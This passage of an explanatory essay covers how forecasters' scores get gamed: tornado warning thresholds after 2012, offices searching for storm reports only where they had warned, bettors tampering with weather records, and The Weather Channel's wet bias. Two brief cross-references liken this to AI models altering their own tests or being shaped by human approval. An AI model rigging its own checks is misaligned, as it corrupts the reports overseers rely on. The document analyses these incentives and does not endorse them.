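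In the simplest version, each group follows a bell curve of the same width. Skill is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. Better radar or training can increase that distance, but moving the threshold doesn't change it.

Suppose forecasters consider warning for 1,000 storms, of which 100 will produce tornadoes, and the peaks are 1.25 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen tornadic storm would then have stronger evidence than a randomly chosen non-tornadic one about 81% of the time. The table compares two thresholds at this level of skill.

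| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 70 | 50 |
| Tornadoes without a warning | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 211 | 95 |
| POD | 70% | 50% |
| FAR | 75% | 66% |
| CSI | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Percent correct | 75.9% | 85.5% |

The forecasters avoid 116 false alarms by raising the threshold, but they miss 20 more tornadoes. Three of the four scores improve, though the forecasters' skill is still 1.25. To reach the lower FAR while still detecting 70 tornadoes, they would have to increase it to about 1.6.

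The change in FAR also understates the drop in false alarms. The number of false alarms fell by more than half, but the number of warnings fell too, so the share of warnings that were false alarms fell by only about nine percentage points, while POD fell by 20. Brooks and Correia calculate that when FAR is near 75%, as it was in the United States in 2008–11, a change in the warning threshold should change POD about twice as much as FAR.

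The assumption that one storm in ten produces a tornado comes from Brooks and Correia's paper. Some such assumption is necessary because nobody records how often a forecaster considered a tornado warning, decided against it and was right. Brooks and Correia call the figure arbitrary, but say that another value would change the numbers without changing the pattern.

### The American goals for tornado warnings

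The US National Weather Service has official goals for POD, FAR and lead time, which is the number of minutes between the warning and the tornado. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, a law on measuring what federal agencies achieve, requires the Service to report on all three.

The early figures below come from the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006), where "accuracy" means POD. The later goals come from *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commerce Department's inspector general.

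| | Fiscal 2004: goal and result | Fiscal 2005: goal and result | Goal as of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD | 72%, 75% | 73%, 75% | at least 72% |
| FAR | 70%, 74% | 73%, 77% | at most 71% |
| Lead time | 12 min, 13 min | 13 min, 13 min | at least 13 min |

In both early years the National Weather Service met its goals for detection and lead time but had too many false alarms. It did not treat this as a serious failure. Its explanation for 2005 was that more detections meant more false alarms with the methods then in use. It added that emergency managers and the media had found a higher FAR "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and better detection.

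The early and later figures are not strictly comparable because the Service changed its method in October 2007. Before then, it issued warnings for whole counties. It now draws a warning area around the storm's likely path and scores each tornado in one-minute segments. POD is the average share of a tornado's segments that fell under a warning, and lead time is averaged over all segments, counting those without a warning as zero.

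A late warning therefore earns partial credit, even for lead time. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a tornado near Dallas on 13 December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. Forecasters issued the warning seven minutes after the tornado touched down, so someone at the starting point had no notice, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. That figure is an average over the tornado's 17 segments, counting both ends. The first seven came before the warning and count as zero, while the last ten came zero to nine minutes after it and add up to 45 minutes.

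Public documents continued to define lead time as the gap between the warning and the tornado's occurrence. Bewley and colleagues found that official lead times since 2017 were 12%, or 0.85 minutes, longer than those measured only to the start of each tornado. Under the official method, if forecasters warn before a tornado forms, each extra minute it stays on the ground adds 30 seconds to its lead time. The new method therefore made warnings look better without any improvement in forecasting. Bewley and colleagues found no document explaining why the Service had adopted it, so the change is not evidence of gaming.

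### The break in 2012

Brooks and Correia needed measures that meant the same thing for all the warnings they studied, from 1986 to 2016. They counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it formed. Before October 2007, the official probability of detection (POD) also counted warnings issued while the tornado was on the ground. Under that definition, a service that never gave advance warning could have scored 100% by warning of each tornado after it had formed.

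Brooks and Correia also averaged lead time only over tornadoes with an advance warning. The older official average had counted all other tornadoes as having zero lead time, so it rose whenever forecasters warned of more tornadoes in advance, even if their warnings came no earlier. They found that all of the long improvement in official lead time came from forecasters warning of more tornadoes in advance.

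The share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from about a quarter in 1986 to nearly 70% in the early 2000s. Part of the rise came from greater skill, most likely thanks to the new Doppler radars of the early 1990s. In the late 1990s, though, forecasters mostly lowered their threshold for issuing a warning, which let them detect many more tornadoes with only a small increase in the false alarm ratio.

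The share of tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to 62.5% in 2012 and about 50% in each of the next four years. Mean lead time for tornadoes warned in advance had shown no trend from 1986 to 2011, averaging 18.8 minutes, but it averaged 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. FAR also fell. Late warnings became more common, and 12.4% of tornadoes got their first warning when already on the ground, almost 40% more than the earlier trend implied.

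Brooks and Correia conclude that the forecasters' skill had hardly changed. On a graph of detections against false alarms, the years before and after the break lie along the same line of constant skill, with the later years at a higher threshold for issuing warnings. A second graph shows a similar pattern using the CSI, which doesn't require a guess about correct negatives. This second check is approximate because the CSI can change slightly when only the threshold changes, as the 1,000-storm example shows.

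A change in the weather is an unlikely explanation. The years after 2011 had fewer tornadoes, but the mix of strong and weak ones was similar, and the small difference in the mix could explain less than a tenth of the fall in detection. There were also fewer large outbreaks. Forecasters usually have fewer misses and fewer false alarms on outbreak days, so this should have made both kinds of error more common, but misses rose while false alarms fell.

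The performance of severe thunderstorm warnings changed little or not at all in 2012, so anything that would have affected both kinds of warning, such as a general decline in forecasting, is unlikely to explain the change in tornado warnings. The tornado record also shows no break in October 2007, when the Service changed both the shape of its warnings and its official scoring.

The default length of a tornado warning also fell from 45 minutes to 30 in 2012. Brooks and Correia count this as a lesser cause of the drop in detections and lead times, since a 30-minute warning can't give 40 minutes' notice and may expire before the tornado forms. But a shorter warning also leaves less time for a tornado to occur, so shortening alone would tend to produce more false alarms. The fall in FAR therefore suggests a higher threshold for issuing warnings.

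The pattern across tornado strengths also suggests both shorter warnings and a higher threshold for issuing them. The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes by damage, from EF0 to EF5. Mean lead time fell at every strength that Brooks and Correia could compare, as it would if all warnings had become shorter. Detection fell mainly among EF0 and EF1 tornadoes. These weak tornadoes are often less clear on radar, so a higher threshold would affect them most.

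### A target or a response to Joplin

In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Official reports after that spring's tornadoes called for fewer false alarms, in the hope that people would take warnings more seriously. Brooks and Correia think that forecasters responded by raising their threshold for issuing a warning. The forecasters may instead have been drifting towards the official goal for the false alarm ratio (FAR).

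The later results fit the second explanation but do not confirm it. Bewley and colleagues found that the Service had met its FAR goal in 9 of the 12 years since fiscal 2011, while consistently missing its goals for detection and lead time. One would expect this pattern if forecasters were working to the FAR goal, but also if they had decided to warn less often for any other reason.

Forecasters could probably meet either goal by moving the threshold, but would have struggled to meet both. In the signal detection model, with one storm in ten tornadic, a POD of 72% and a FAR of 71% together require the peaks to be about 1.44 standard deviations apart. Brooks and Correia put the actual distance in 2008–11 at between 1 and 1.35. The official POD is a little higher than theirs because it gives credit for late warnings. Allowing for the five-point difference in 2011 reduces the required distance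 to about 1.35, the top of their range.

Raising the threshold was a poor choice if forecasters wanted to meet as many goals as possible. In 2004 and 2005 they met two of the three goals by tolerating false alarms, but after 2011 they usually met only one. A change in what the public and officials asked of forecasters can explain why they changed course in 2012. The FAR goal isn't enough to explain it, because the goal had existed for years without having this effect, and in 2005 the Service had openly defended missing it.

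The two explanations may overlap. Managers who wanted fewer false alarms after Joplin could have pressed offices to meet the FAR goal, and forecasters might then have been responding to both the goal and the concern behind it. The thunderstorm comparison can't separate the explanations, because we would expect no change under either one. The Service's 2006 list of goals includes none for severe thunderstorm warnings, and the calls for fewer false alarms were about tornadoes. Aviation forecasts would be a more useful comparison, because they had their own false-alarm goal and nothing to do with Joplin.

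Records of individual decisions would be better still. Brooks and Correia chose to study the whole body of warnings rather than the decisions behind them. Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause of the decline, although they interviewed people who acknowledged it, and they cited Brooks and Correia's explanation. There is no published admission that anyone withheld a warning to improve a score.

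Whether the new threshold served the public better is a separate question. False alarms seem to lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

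This supports the critics who wanted fewer false alarms, but not necessarily the way forecasters reduced them. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties, and concluded that the Service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other. Their study compares places rather than thresholds, and its data end eight years before the 2012 change, so it can't show how many more or fewer people died because of that change.

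Two other findings suggest that the harm was smaller than the fall in POD implies. The extra misses were mostly weak tornadoes, and Bewley and colleagues found that the Service had met its lead-time goal for tornadoes of EF3 or stronger since 2008. Brooks and Correia also cite earlier work by Simmons and Sutter, which found that increasing lead times up to about 15 minutes reduced deaths, but that further increases had little or no benefit. However, an average of 15.6 minutes includes many warnings that gave people much less time.

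The evidence better supports a response to the criticism after Joplin, so the case is not a clear example of gaming. It does show that a single goal can mislead, because someone who saw only the FAR results would have concluded that warnings had improved. Brooks and Correia recommend setting goals for detection and false alarms together, tracking skill separately, and choosing the threshold from estimates of how much harm each kind of error does. They knew of no work that had made those estimates.

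### Proposals for better goals

The official goals treat all tornadoes alike. Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, who all worked for the Service, point out in *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that an office could give ample warning of several significant tornadoes, miss a series of weak ones and end up with a POD of about 60%. They proposed scoring each warning by the tornado's strength as well as the lead time, with no extra credit for more than 25 minutes, partly to stop offices from favouring very long warnings. Their score ignores false alarms, which they would continue to track through FAR, so forecasters would still be judged by two separate numbers, one improved by lowering the threshold for issuing a warning and the other by raising it.

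Bewley and colleagues also recommended measuring deaths and economic losses, which in principle would tie the threshold to what matters to the public. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Service's parent agency, agreed only in part. It replied that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of those kill one person. A yearly death toll would therefore depend heavily on where a few tornadoes happened to strike. NOAA offered only to test a measure of deaths internally, but it accepted a recommendation to reconsider how it measures lead time.

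None of this had replaced the existing goals by mid-2025, and NOAA's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) still listed tornado warning lead time as an official goal. A bill described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tornado Observations Research and Notification Assessment for Development of Operations Act* (2025) would add measures of whether warnings change what people do. Those measures would address the worry that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings more directly than FAR does, since FAR only measures how often warnings turn out to be false.

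More recent criticism has been about missing warnings. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, 2026) lists examples from October 2026, including a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, that had no warning despite clear radar signs of tornado debris. Gerard did not think the past two years' budget and staffing cuts were specifically to blame. If forecasters respond by lowering their threshold for issuing warnings while the official goals stay the same, detections and false alarms should both rise. That would strengthen the case that they were also responding to criticism in 2012, rather than to the FAR goal.

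## Changing the record that the forecast is checked against

The probability of detection (POD) and the false alarm ratio (FAR) depend on both the warnings and a list of events. For severe thunderstorms in the United States, that list comes largely from people who report seeing hail or wind damage. If a storm drops large hail on empty land, nobody reports it, and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. The National Weather Service offices that issue the warnings also collect the reports. An office can therefore raise its scores without forecasting any better, either by looking harder for reports or by warning only where someone is likely to make one.

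Hales (1987), in *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program*, described offices doing both. The Service had begun verifying its severe storm warnings in 1979. A severe event was a tornado, hail at least 3/4 inch across, a thunderstorm gust of at least 50 knots, or significant wind damage. The Service calculated POD from events but FAR from counties, and a single event during the warning verified a county.

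Hales listed several ways an office could improve its scores. It could learn to read the radar better, demand stronger evidence before warning, consider how likely a report was before deciding to warn, or search for reports after the storm. Only the first would make its forecasts more skilful.

### Before and after 1980

Hales compared the storm records for 1976–79 and 1980–83. He put 1979 in the earlier period because offices could not respond to their scores until they had seen the first year's results.

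Reports of severe thunderstorms rose by more than 10,000 nationally, or 86%. They rose by 209% in Ohio and not at all in Mississippi. The number of counties warned each year showed no particular trend, so Hales concluded that the national scores had improved because the Service was recording more events, not because it was issuing fewer warnings. Stormier weather probably doesn't explain the extra reports, since the number of reported tornadoes had levelled off by the mid-1970s. But wind and hail reports had already been rising through the 1970s, so some of the 86% increase may have been a continuation of that trend.

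In Missouri, reports rose by 330% in the area covered by the Columbia office and by 62% in the rest of the state. In the earlier period, the counties around Kansas City and St. Louis had ten to a hundred times as many reports for their size as some nearby rural counties. In the later period, Columbia's county overtook both cities, and reports were spread much more evenly across the Columbia office's area.

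In 1980, Columbia's staff had begun contacting civil defence agencies, local police and others after storms. Hales also mentioned a new radar installed in December 1977, a new station manager in 1979, and a better-trained network of volunteer spotters after 1980. Any of these could have increased the number of reports even if nobody cared about the scores. The office also issued many more warnings, so it had not improved its scores by warning less often.

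The other Missouri offices were under the same verification system, so comparing Columbia with them can't show how much of its increase was a response to scoring, but it does show how much one office's practices can change the storm record. Ohio is a simpler case, because reports there tripled while the frequency of warnings changed little. Ohio's offices trained spotters and followed up storms vigorously, and they had some of the best verification scores in the country.

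### The Oklahoma City surveys

The clearest evidence comes from Oklahoma City, where the office began extensive post-storm surveys in 1983. The table shows Hales's figures for the office and the approximate numbers of events with and without a warning, calculated from the POD.

| Year | County warnings | Recorded events | Events with a warning | Events without a warning | POD | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
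| 1976 | 270 | 116 | 52 | 64 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 1978 | 321 | 109 | 55 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1982 | 563 | 258 | 131 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1983 | 551 | 499 | 364 | 135 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 1984 | 568 | 509 | 400 | 109 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 1985 | 543 | 558 | 432 | 126 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

From 1982 to 1983, the number of county warnings barely changed, but recorded events almost doubled and the false alarm ratio fell from 0.80 to 0.51. Hales credited part of the office's improvement to better science and technology, and a significant part to the surveys.

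He also noted in passing that the office contacted only the counties it had warned. This explains why events with a warning rose by 233 in 1983, while events without one rose by only 8. A stormier year should have produced many more of both, unless the forecasters had also become much better at choosing where to warn.

The surveys probably made FAR more accurate, because many of the earlier "false alarms" must have been real storms that nobody had reported. But the surveys may have made POD less accurate. If the office had also searched the unwarned counties and found the same proportion of additional events there, there would have been about 353 events without a warning in 1983 instead of 135, and POD would have stayed at 0.51.

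Even if every new entry in the record were true, the office's scores would still be too high, because it searched only where it had warned and so would not find the events it had missed. Hales did not explain why the office did this. It may have been trying to raise its scores, or it may just have wanted to save time.

Hales thought searching for reports had probably improved the service to the public. Forecasters learned from it when their warnings had been right, and it encouraged them to warn outlying counties. The Oklahoma City office and the one in Shreveport, Louisiana, which also searched hard, issued more warnings than any others in the country in 1984 and 1985, yet were at or near the top in every verification score. But forecasters who search only the counties they warned won't find the storms they failed to warn about.

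### Counties with few people

An office that doesn't search for reports can protect its scores by not warning the places that send few. Hales found very large differences in reporting between neighbouring counties. Pulaski County in Arkansas, which contains Little Rock, had 108 severe thunderstorm reports per 1,000 square miles in 1980–83. Neighbouring Grant County, which is about the same size but has less than 5% of Pulaski's population, had six, and the weather can't differ that much over such a short distance.

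Similarly, in 1976–79, forecasters warned some outlying Missouri counties of severe thunderstorms less than a quarter as often as urban ones. Hales suspected that, besides the radar, forecasters considered whether anyone had already reported severe weather from the storm and how likely they were to receive a report from the county. Some forecasters confirmed this to him. An existing report is good evidence that a storm is severe, but the likelihood of a future report reflects the county's population more than the storm's severity.

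This is close to an admission of gaming, although it comes second-hand from forecasters Hales did not name. But the pattern already existed in 1976–79, before offices had seen any scores, so scoring cannot have created it. Forecasters may have wanted to avoid apparent false alarms even when nobody was counting them, and scoring then gave them another reason.

A small population is not in itself a good reason to demand stronger evidence before warning of a storm. The best warning threshold depends on the ratio of the harm from a missed storm to the harm from a needless warning. With a tenth as many people in the storm's path, both harms are roughly a tenth as large, so the ratio stays about the same.

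An incomplete record can mislead even an honest forecaster. In 1976–79, the Service issued 205 warnings for Lincoln County, a thinly populated part of eastern Colorado where people reported only four severe events. Forecasters later tightened their criteria for warning in the region. They may have been protecting their scores, or they may have sincerely concluded from these numbers that they were warning too often. Hales thought many of the warnings had probably been valid. When storm chasers from a research laboratory searched an area east of Denver, the number of severe reports there rose markedly.

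Some offices accepted lower scores. The offices in Denver and Jackson, Mississippi, told Hales that they warned whenever a storm met their criteria, with little concern for whether anyone would confirm it. In 1984 both had only fair PODs, but they warned of all of the most serious storms in their areas, seven around Denver and 12 around Jackson.

### Why a proper score doesn't help

Suppose that an office issued probabilities instead of warnings, and that the Service judged them by the Brier score. A forecaster believes that the chance of severe hail in a rural county is 60%, but knows that people there report only one hailstorm in five. The chance that the record will show hail is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The forecaster can expect these scores:

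- Reporting 60%: 0.12 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.88 × 0.6² = 0.336
- Reporting 12%: 0.12 × (1 − 0.12)² + 0.88 × 0.12² = 0.106

The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by telling the county that the chance of hail is 12%. The Brier score is strictly proper, so it rewards an honest probability for the event being scored. Here that event is someone reporting hail, but the residents want to know whether it will hail.

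The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to influence the record after issuing a forecast. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01 if a hail report turns up and 0.81 if none does, so searching for reports can improve the score. The scores are reversed for a forecaster who said 10%, who does better by not searching. An office that wanted the best possible Brier score would therefore search much as Oklahoma City did. A forecaster who also kept the record, like the earlier one who read the rain gauge, could skip the search and enter whichever outcome scored best. An AI model that alters its own tests could do the same (see "What models do under the same kinds of score").

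### Scoring only the most serious storms

Hales proposed a separate POD for significant events because people are likely to report a very destructive storm wherever it strikes. These events would include tornadoes rated F2 or higher on the damage scale then in use, gusts of at least 65 knots, and hail at least two inches across. Any storm that killed someone, injured three people or did more than $50,000 of non-agricultural damage would also count. About 12% of the severe events recorded in 1982–85 met this standard.

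He expected the new measure to encourage forecasters to warn rural counties and to reduce offices' "temptation" to manipulate reports of borderline events. He gave no example of such manipulation, but offices had a clear incentive for it, because a report of hail just over 3/4 inch across could verify a warning just as well as a report of a hailstorm that did tens of millions of dollars of damage.

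The proposal had weaknesses, some of which Hales acknowledged. The damage limit is easier to reach in a city, and some significant storms in empty country would still go unreported. Each score would also depend on only a few storms. If Denver had missed one of its seven significant storms in 1984, its score would have fallen from 100% to 86%. An office could also get a perfect score by warning of every storm. Hales was willing to accept more false alarms because any one place is so rarely under a warning that people might keep listening. Simmons and Sutter later found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, which weakens his argument, at least for tornado warnings.

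Hales also argued that the Service should stop comparing offices with one another, and suggested that comparing each office with its own past might be more meaningful. But comparing Oklahoma City with its own past would not have helped, because its scores jumped as soon as it changed how it collected reports.

### One report is still enough

The Service kept the same basic rule when it moved away from county-wide warnings in 2007. Ramsey, Ortega and Lakshmanan explain in *A Technique For Spatial Evaluation of Severe Thunderstorm Warnings* that one qualifying report anywhere in the warning area verified the whole warning, and that broken tree limbs could qualify. They point out that a forecaster could game this rule by drawing an unnecessarily large area, because it would be more likely to contain a report.

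They also note that offices often stopped collecting reports once they had one, to save time and staff. Stopping this early will often miss the largest hail. It could also leave a cluster of reports at the official minimum size, but such a cluster would be weak evidence of gaming because people tend to judge hail by comparing it with familiar objects. A US penny is 3/4 inch across, and a quarter is close to the one-inch minimum that the Service later adopted.

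Ramsey and colleagues tested a way to check warnings without relying on anyone to report hail. For 15 periods between November 2008 and May 2010, they compared the areas under warning with radar estimates of where hail had fallen. In Missouri on 6 April 2010, a storm faded soon after forecasters issued a warning. Hail fell in one end of the warning area, and the rest was a large false alarm. Under the official rule, a single hail report from that end would have made the entire warning count as correct.

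Radar can also detect hail that falls where nobody lives. But it only estimates the hail's size, and a record based only on hail could make a correct warning of damaging wind look like a false alarm.

Later work on storm records weakly supports Hales. *Biases in the Severe Weather Report Database* (LaRocca and Banacos, 2018) examined reports from Vermont and northern New York from 1950 to 2016. Wind and hail reports were more common where more people lived, and they rose sharply after 1985, which LaRocca and Banacos attribute to the national verification programme. Tornado reports showed neither pattern, which fits Hales's argument that the most dramatic events get recorded anyway, but there were only 59 of them. The rise in wind and hail reports also came several years after Hales dated the start of verification, so something local may have contributed.

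Ortega and Meyer (2010), in *Comparing Storm Data reports to National Weather Service severe storm watches*, note that the official US record of severe weather consists of reports that the Service collects while verifying its warnings. Researchers also use this record to study where severe storms occur and to evaluate algorithms. If offices look for reports only where they issued warnings, an algorithm that detects the storms they missed may appear to raise false alarms.

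### Bettors who interfere with the record

People who bet on the weather also win or lose according to a recorded outcome, and some have tried to change the record. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026), the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes an 1871 newspaper report of speculators "stopping up the pipes" to win bets on rain. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures. Others in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to newspapers. The Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to reject any report with erasures.

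In April 2026, someone may have tampered with temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Polymarket, an online prediction market, used those readings to settle bets on the city's highest temperature each day. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped unexpectedly on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. On the 15th, the recorded temperature fell from an afternoon high of 18.8°C to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures, and each day's total was more than double what was typical that month.

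Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who made a profit of $21,398 on 15 April from a $119 bet. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account. No other station in the area recorded the temperature jump, and online commentators speculated that someone had used a lighter or a hairdryer to heat the sensor. The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about possible tampering, and the investigation was still open at the end of August. There is strong evidence that something artificial heated the sensor, but the public evidence against any particular bettor is circumstantial.

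Another case offers more direct evidence of motive. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. People had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile would not count. Fabian (2026), *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, describes how people who wanted the answer to be "no" pressed him to say that the missile had been intercepted. Someone circulated a forged email in which he agreed to make the change. A bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him. Others threatened his life, and one complained that he was about to make them lose $900,000.

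Fabian refused to change the report and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The missile had already landed, so the bettors could only try to change how it was reported. Influencing the event itself is a separate problem (see "Forecasts that change what they predict").

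After the Paris readings, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport, but its bets still depended on a single site. Kalshi, a rival market, took a different approach in August 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reports that The Weather Company will check the readings used to settle Kalshi's bets against nearby stations and weather models. This should catch a five-degree jump that no other station shows, but it is less likely to catch a change of a fraction of a degree, which may be enough to win a bet if the temperature is already close to the next whole number.

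Comparing instruments would not have protected Fabian, since bettors can put pressure on anyone whose report might settle a bet. Regulators can try to stop exchanges from offering the most vulnerable bets. In March 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked exchanges to consult regulators before opening markets that might be easy to manipulate, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). But the Paris bets were on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which US regulators do not oversee.

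## Forecasts shaded for an audience or a reputation

Many forecasters depend less on an official score than on viewers, clients or colleagues, who judge forecasts informally and may complain more about one kind of error than another, or remember only the forecasts that stood out. A forecaster who cares more about these people's reactions than about the score can gain by misreporting, even when the score is strictly proper.

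### The wet bias

The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster and website, is one of the main sources of weather forecasts for the American public. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of its rain probabilities with hourly records from nearby weather stations. The forecasts, collected for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006, ran from the same day to nine days ahead.

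When The Weather Channel's same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The channel issued that forecast 4,930 times, more often than any other same-day probability. Its forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so it exaggerated the chance of rain mostly at the low end. Overforecasting rain like this is called a wet bias.

The bias made the Brier score worse. With rain on 5.5% of days, a constant report of 20% scores 0.073 and a report of 5.5% scores 0.052. Correcting this one value would have improved the average for all same-day forecasts from 0.095 to about 0.089.

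It could also cost people money if they took the number literally. Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for $100, and rain on uncovered concrete does $1,000 of damage. Covering it saves money on average when the chance of rain is above 10%, so the builder covers it when the forecast is 20%. If the true chance is 5.5%, leaving it uncovered would have cost an average of $55 instead of $100.

### Software or policy

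Bickel and Kim offered an innocent explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited a description of the weather, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example. A program then adjusted the underlying numbers, including the chance of rain, as little as it could to fit the new description. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, and seemed to treat all dry values as nearly equivalent. A forecaster could therefore have believed that the chance of rain was 5% and chosen a suitable description without noticing that the website showed 20%.

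Nate Silver, a statistician who writes about forecasting, gave a different explanation in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), in a passage that a reader posted on the economics website Econlib (2014). Silver writes that the bias was deliberate and that The Weather Channel was willing to admit it. Viewers are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Silver quotes Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel, who said that with "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble."

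Rose was also the source of the explanation about the editing program, which the conference version of Bickel and Kim's study attributes to correspondence with him in December 2007. The two explanations are compatible, since a company may have little reason to fix a program whose errors please its viewers. Rose's remark to Silver explains why the company would want a wet bias, but it doesn't establish that anyone designed the program to produce one or that individual forecasters misreported their beliefs.

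The pattern of errors doesn't settle the matter either. The same-day bias averaged 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the other months. Rain disrupts the most outdoor plans in summer, but summer is probably also when forecasters most often add "isolated thunder" to a description. Forecasts made eight days ahead were too wet by an average of 5.2 points, the same as same-day forecasts, although people rarely edited the eight-day forecasts. Software could therefore produce a wet bias without human editing.

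A general fear of missed rain would also have distorted the higher probabilities, but The Weather Channel's 40% forecasts were about right. Suppose viewers judged forecasts by the Brier score but gave rainy days 4.3 times the weight of dry ones. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 5.5% would then do best by reporting 20%, as The Weather Channel did, but one who believed it was 40% would do best by reporting 74%. Silver's explanation fits better if viewers react to a threshold, ignoring a 5% chance of rain but taking an umbrella at 20%, because then only the low probabilities need raising.

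### How an audience judges a forecast

In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980), Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, to rate imaginary forecasts for a day on which it had rained. The higher the probability of rain, the better they rated the forecast. They rated low probabilities somewhat more harshly, and high ones more generously, for a day in December than for one in July.

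These ratings were reasonable, because the Brier score would also put the forecasts in that order on a wet day. But if viewers judge forecasts only when it rains, like the newspaper that looked up forecasts only after floods, the forecaster can please everyone by always giving a high probability. Developers who train AI models on human approval face a related problem (see "What models do under the same kinds of score").

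The same study offers little support for adjusting forecasts on the grounds that the public can't understand probabilities. Ninety per cent of the participants chose the correct meaning of an 80% chance of rain, and two-thirds thought a numerical probability more useful than the alternatives. But only 39% knew that the number was the chance of rain at a particular point, and most of the others thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Raising a 5% forecast to 20% would not correct that mistake. Most participants were students recruited through a campus newspaper advertisement, though, so a television audience might have done worse.

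Some broadcasters may also shade forecasts to attract viewers. According to MPR News' *CNN* (2016), the CNN meteorologist Chad Myers said that managers at some local stations encouraged forecasters to inflate snowfall totals to increase interest in a storm. Another broadcast meteorologist said that in 30 years nobody had ever asked for this. Both accounts may be true, since stations differ. Silver describes a study of local television forecasts in which a Kansas City meteorologist's forecasts of a 100% chance of rain were wrong about a third of the time. Either overconfidence or pressure from a manager could explain these errors.

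### Avoiding 50%

In its forecasts for eight days ahead, The Weather Channel also rarely gave a 50% chance of rain. It did so only 95 times, compared with 1,255 times for a 40% chance and 4,082 times for a 60% chance.

There is better evidence that this was deliberate. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would think it meant the forecaster didn't know. They point out that this reading is mistaken. It rained on about 22% of the days they studied, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual.

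Silver says that commercial forecasters in effect flip a coin to move a 50% forecast up to 60% or down to 40%. This would do little damage, because either change adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score of a forecaster who believes 50%. But coin flips can't explain why forecasts of 60% were more than three times as common as forecasts of 40% eight days ahead, because a fair coin would have moved about as many forecasts down as up.

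The larger problem was that the long-range forecasts were far too confident. Across the probabilities The Weather Channel issued nine days ahead, the observed frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32%. Forecasting 60% when the chance is 32% adds about 0.08 to the expected Brier score, eight times the penalty for forecasting 60% when the chance is 50%. Giving the average frequency of rain every day would have scored better than The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead. These forecasts came almost entirely from computers, so the policy on 50% explains the gap in the probabilities issued but probably not most of the error.

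CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses, also favoured some probabilities and avoided others in its long-range forecasts. Its founder told Bickel and colleagues that the long-range data contained no usable probabilities, so the company had derived them from predicted rainfall totals. A crude method can therefore produce an odd set of probabilities even when nobody is trying to please an audience.

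### Is the government forecaster a fair comparison?

The 2011 study covered 12.8 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. It compared The Weather Channel and CustomWeather with the National Weather Service, which evaluates its own forecasters with measures including the Brier score. If commercial pressure causes a wet bias, the government's forecasts should show less of it than the commercial ones.

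The table shows the average forecast probability of rain minus the observed frequency, in percentage points. A positive number means the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on average. The warm season is April to September.

| | Season | 1 day ahead | 2 days ahead | 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Warm | +6.4 | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| | Cool | +1.4 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
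| The Weather Channel, 2008–10 | Warm | +0.6 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| | Cool | +3.2 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
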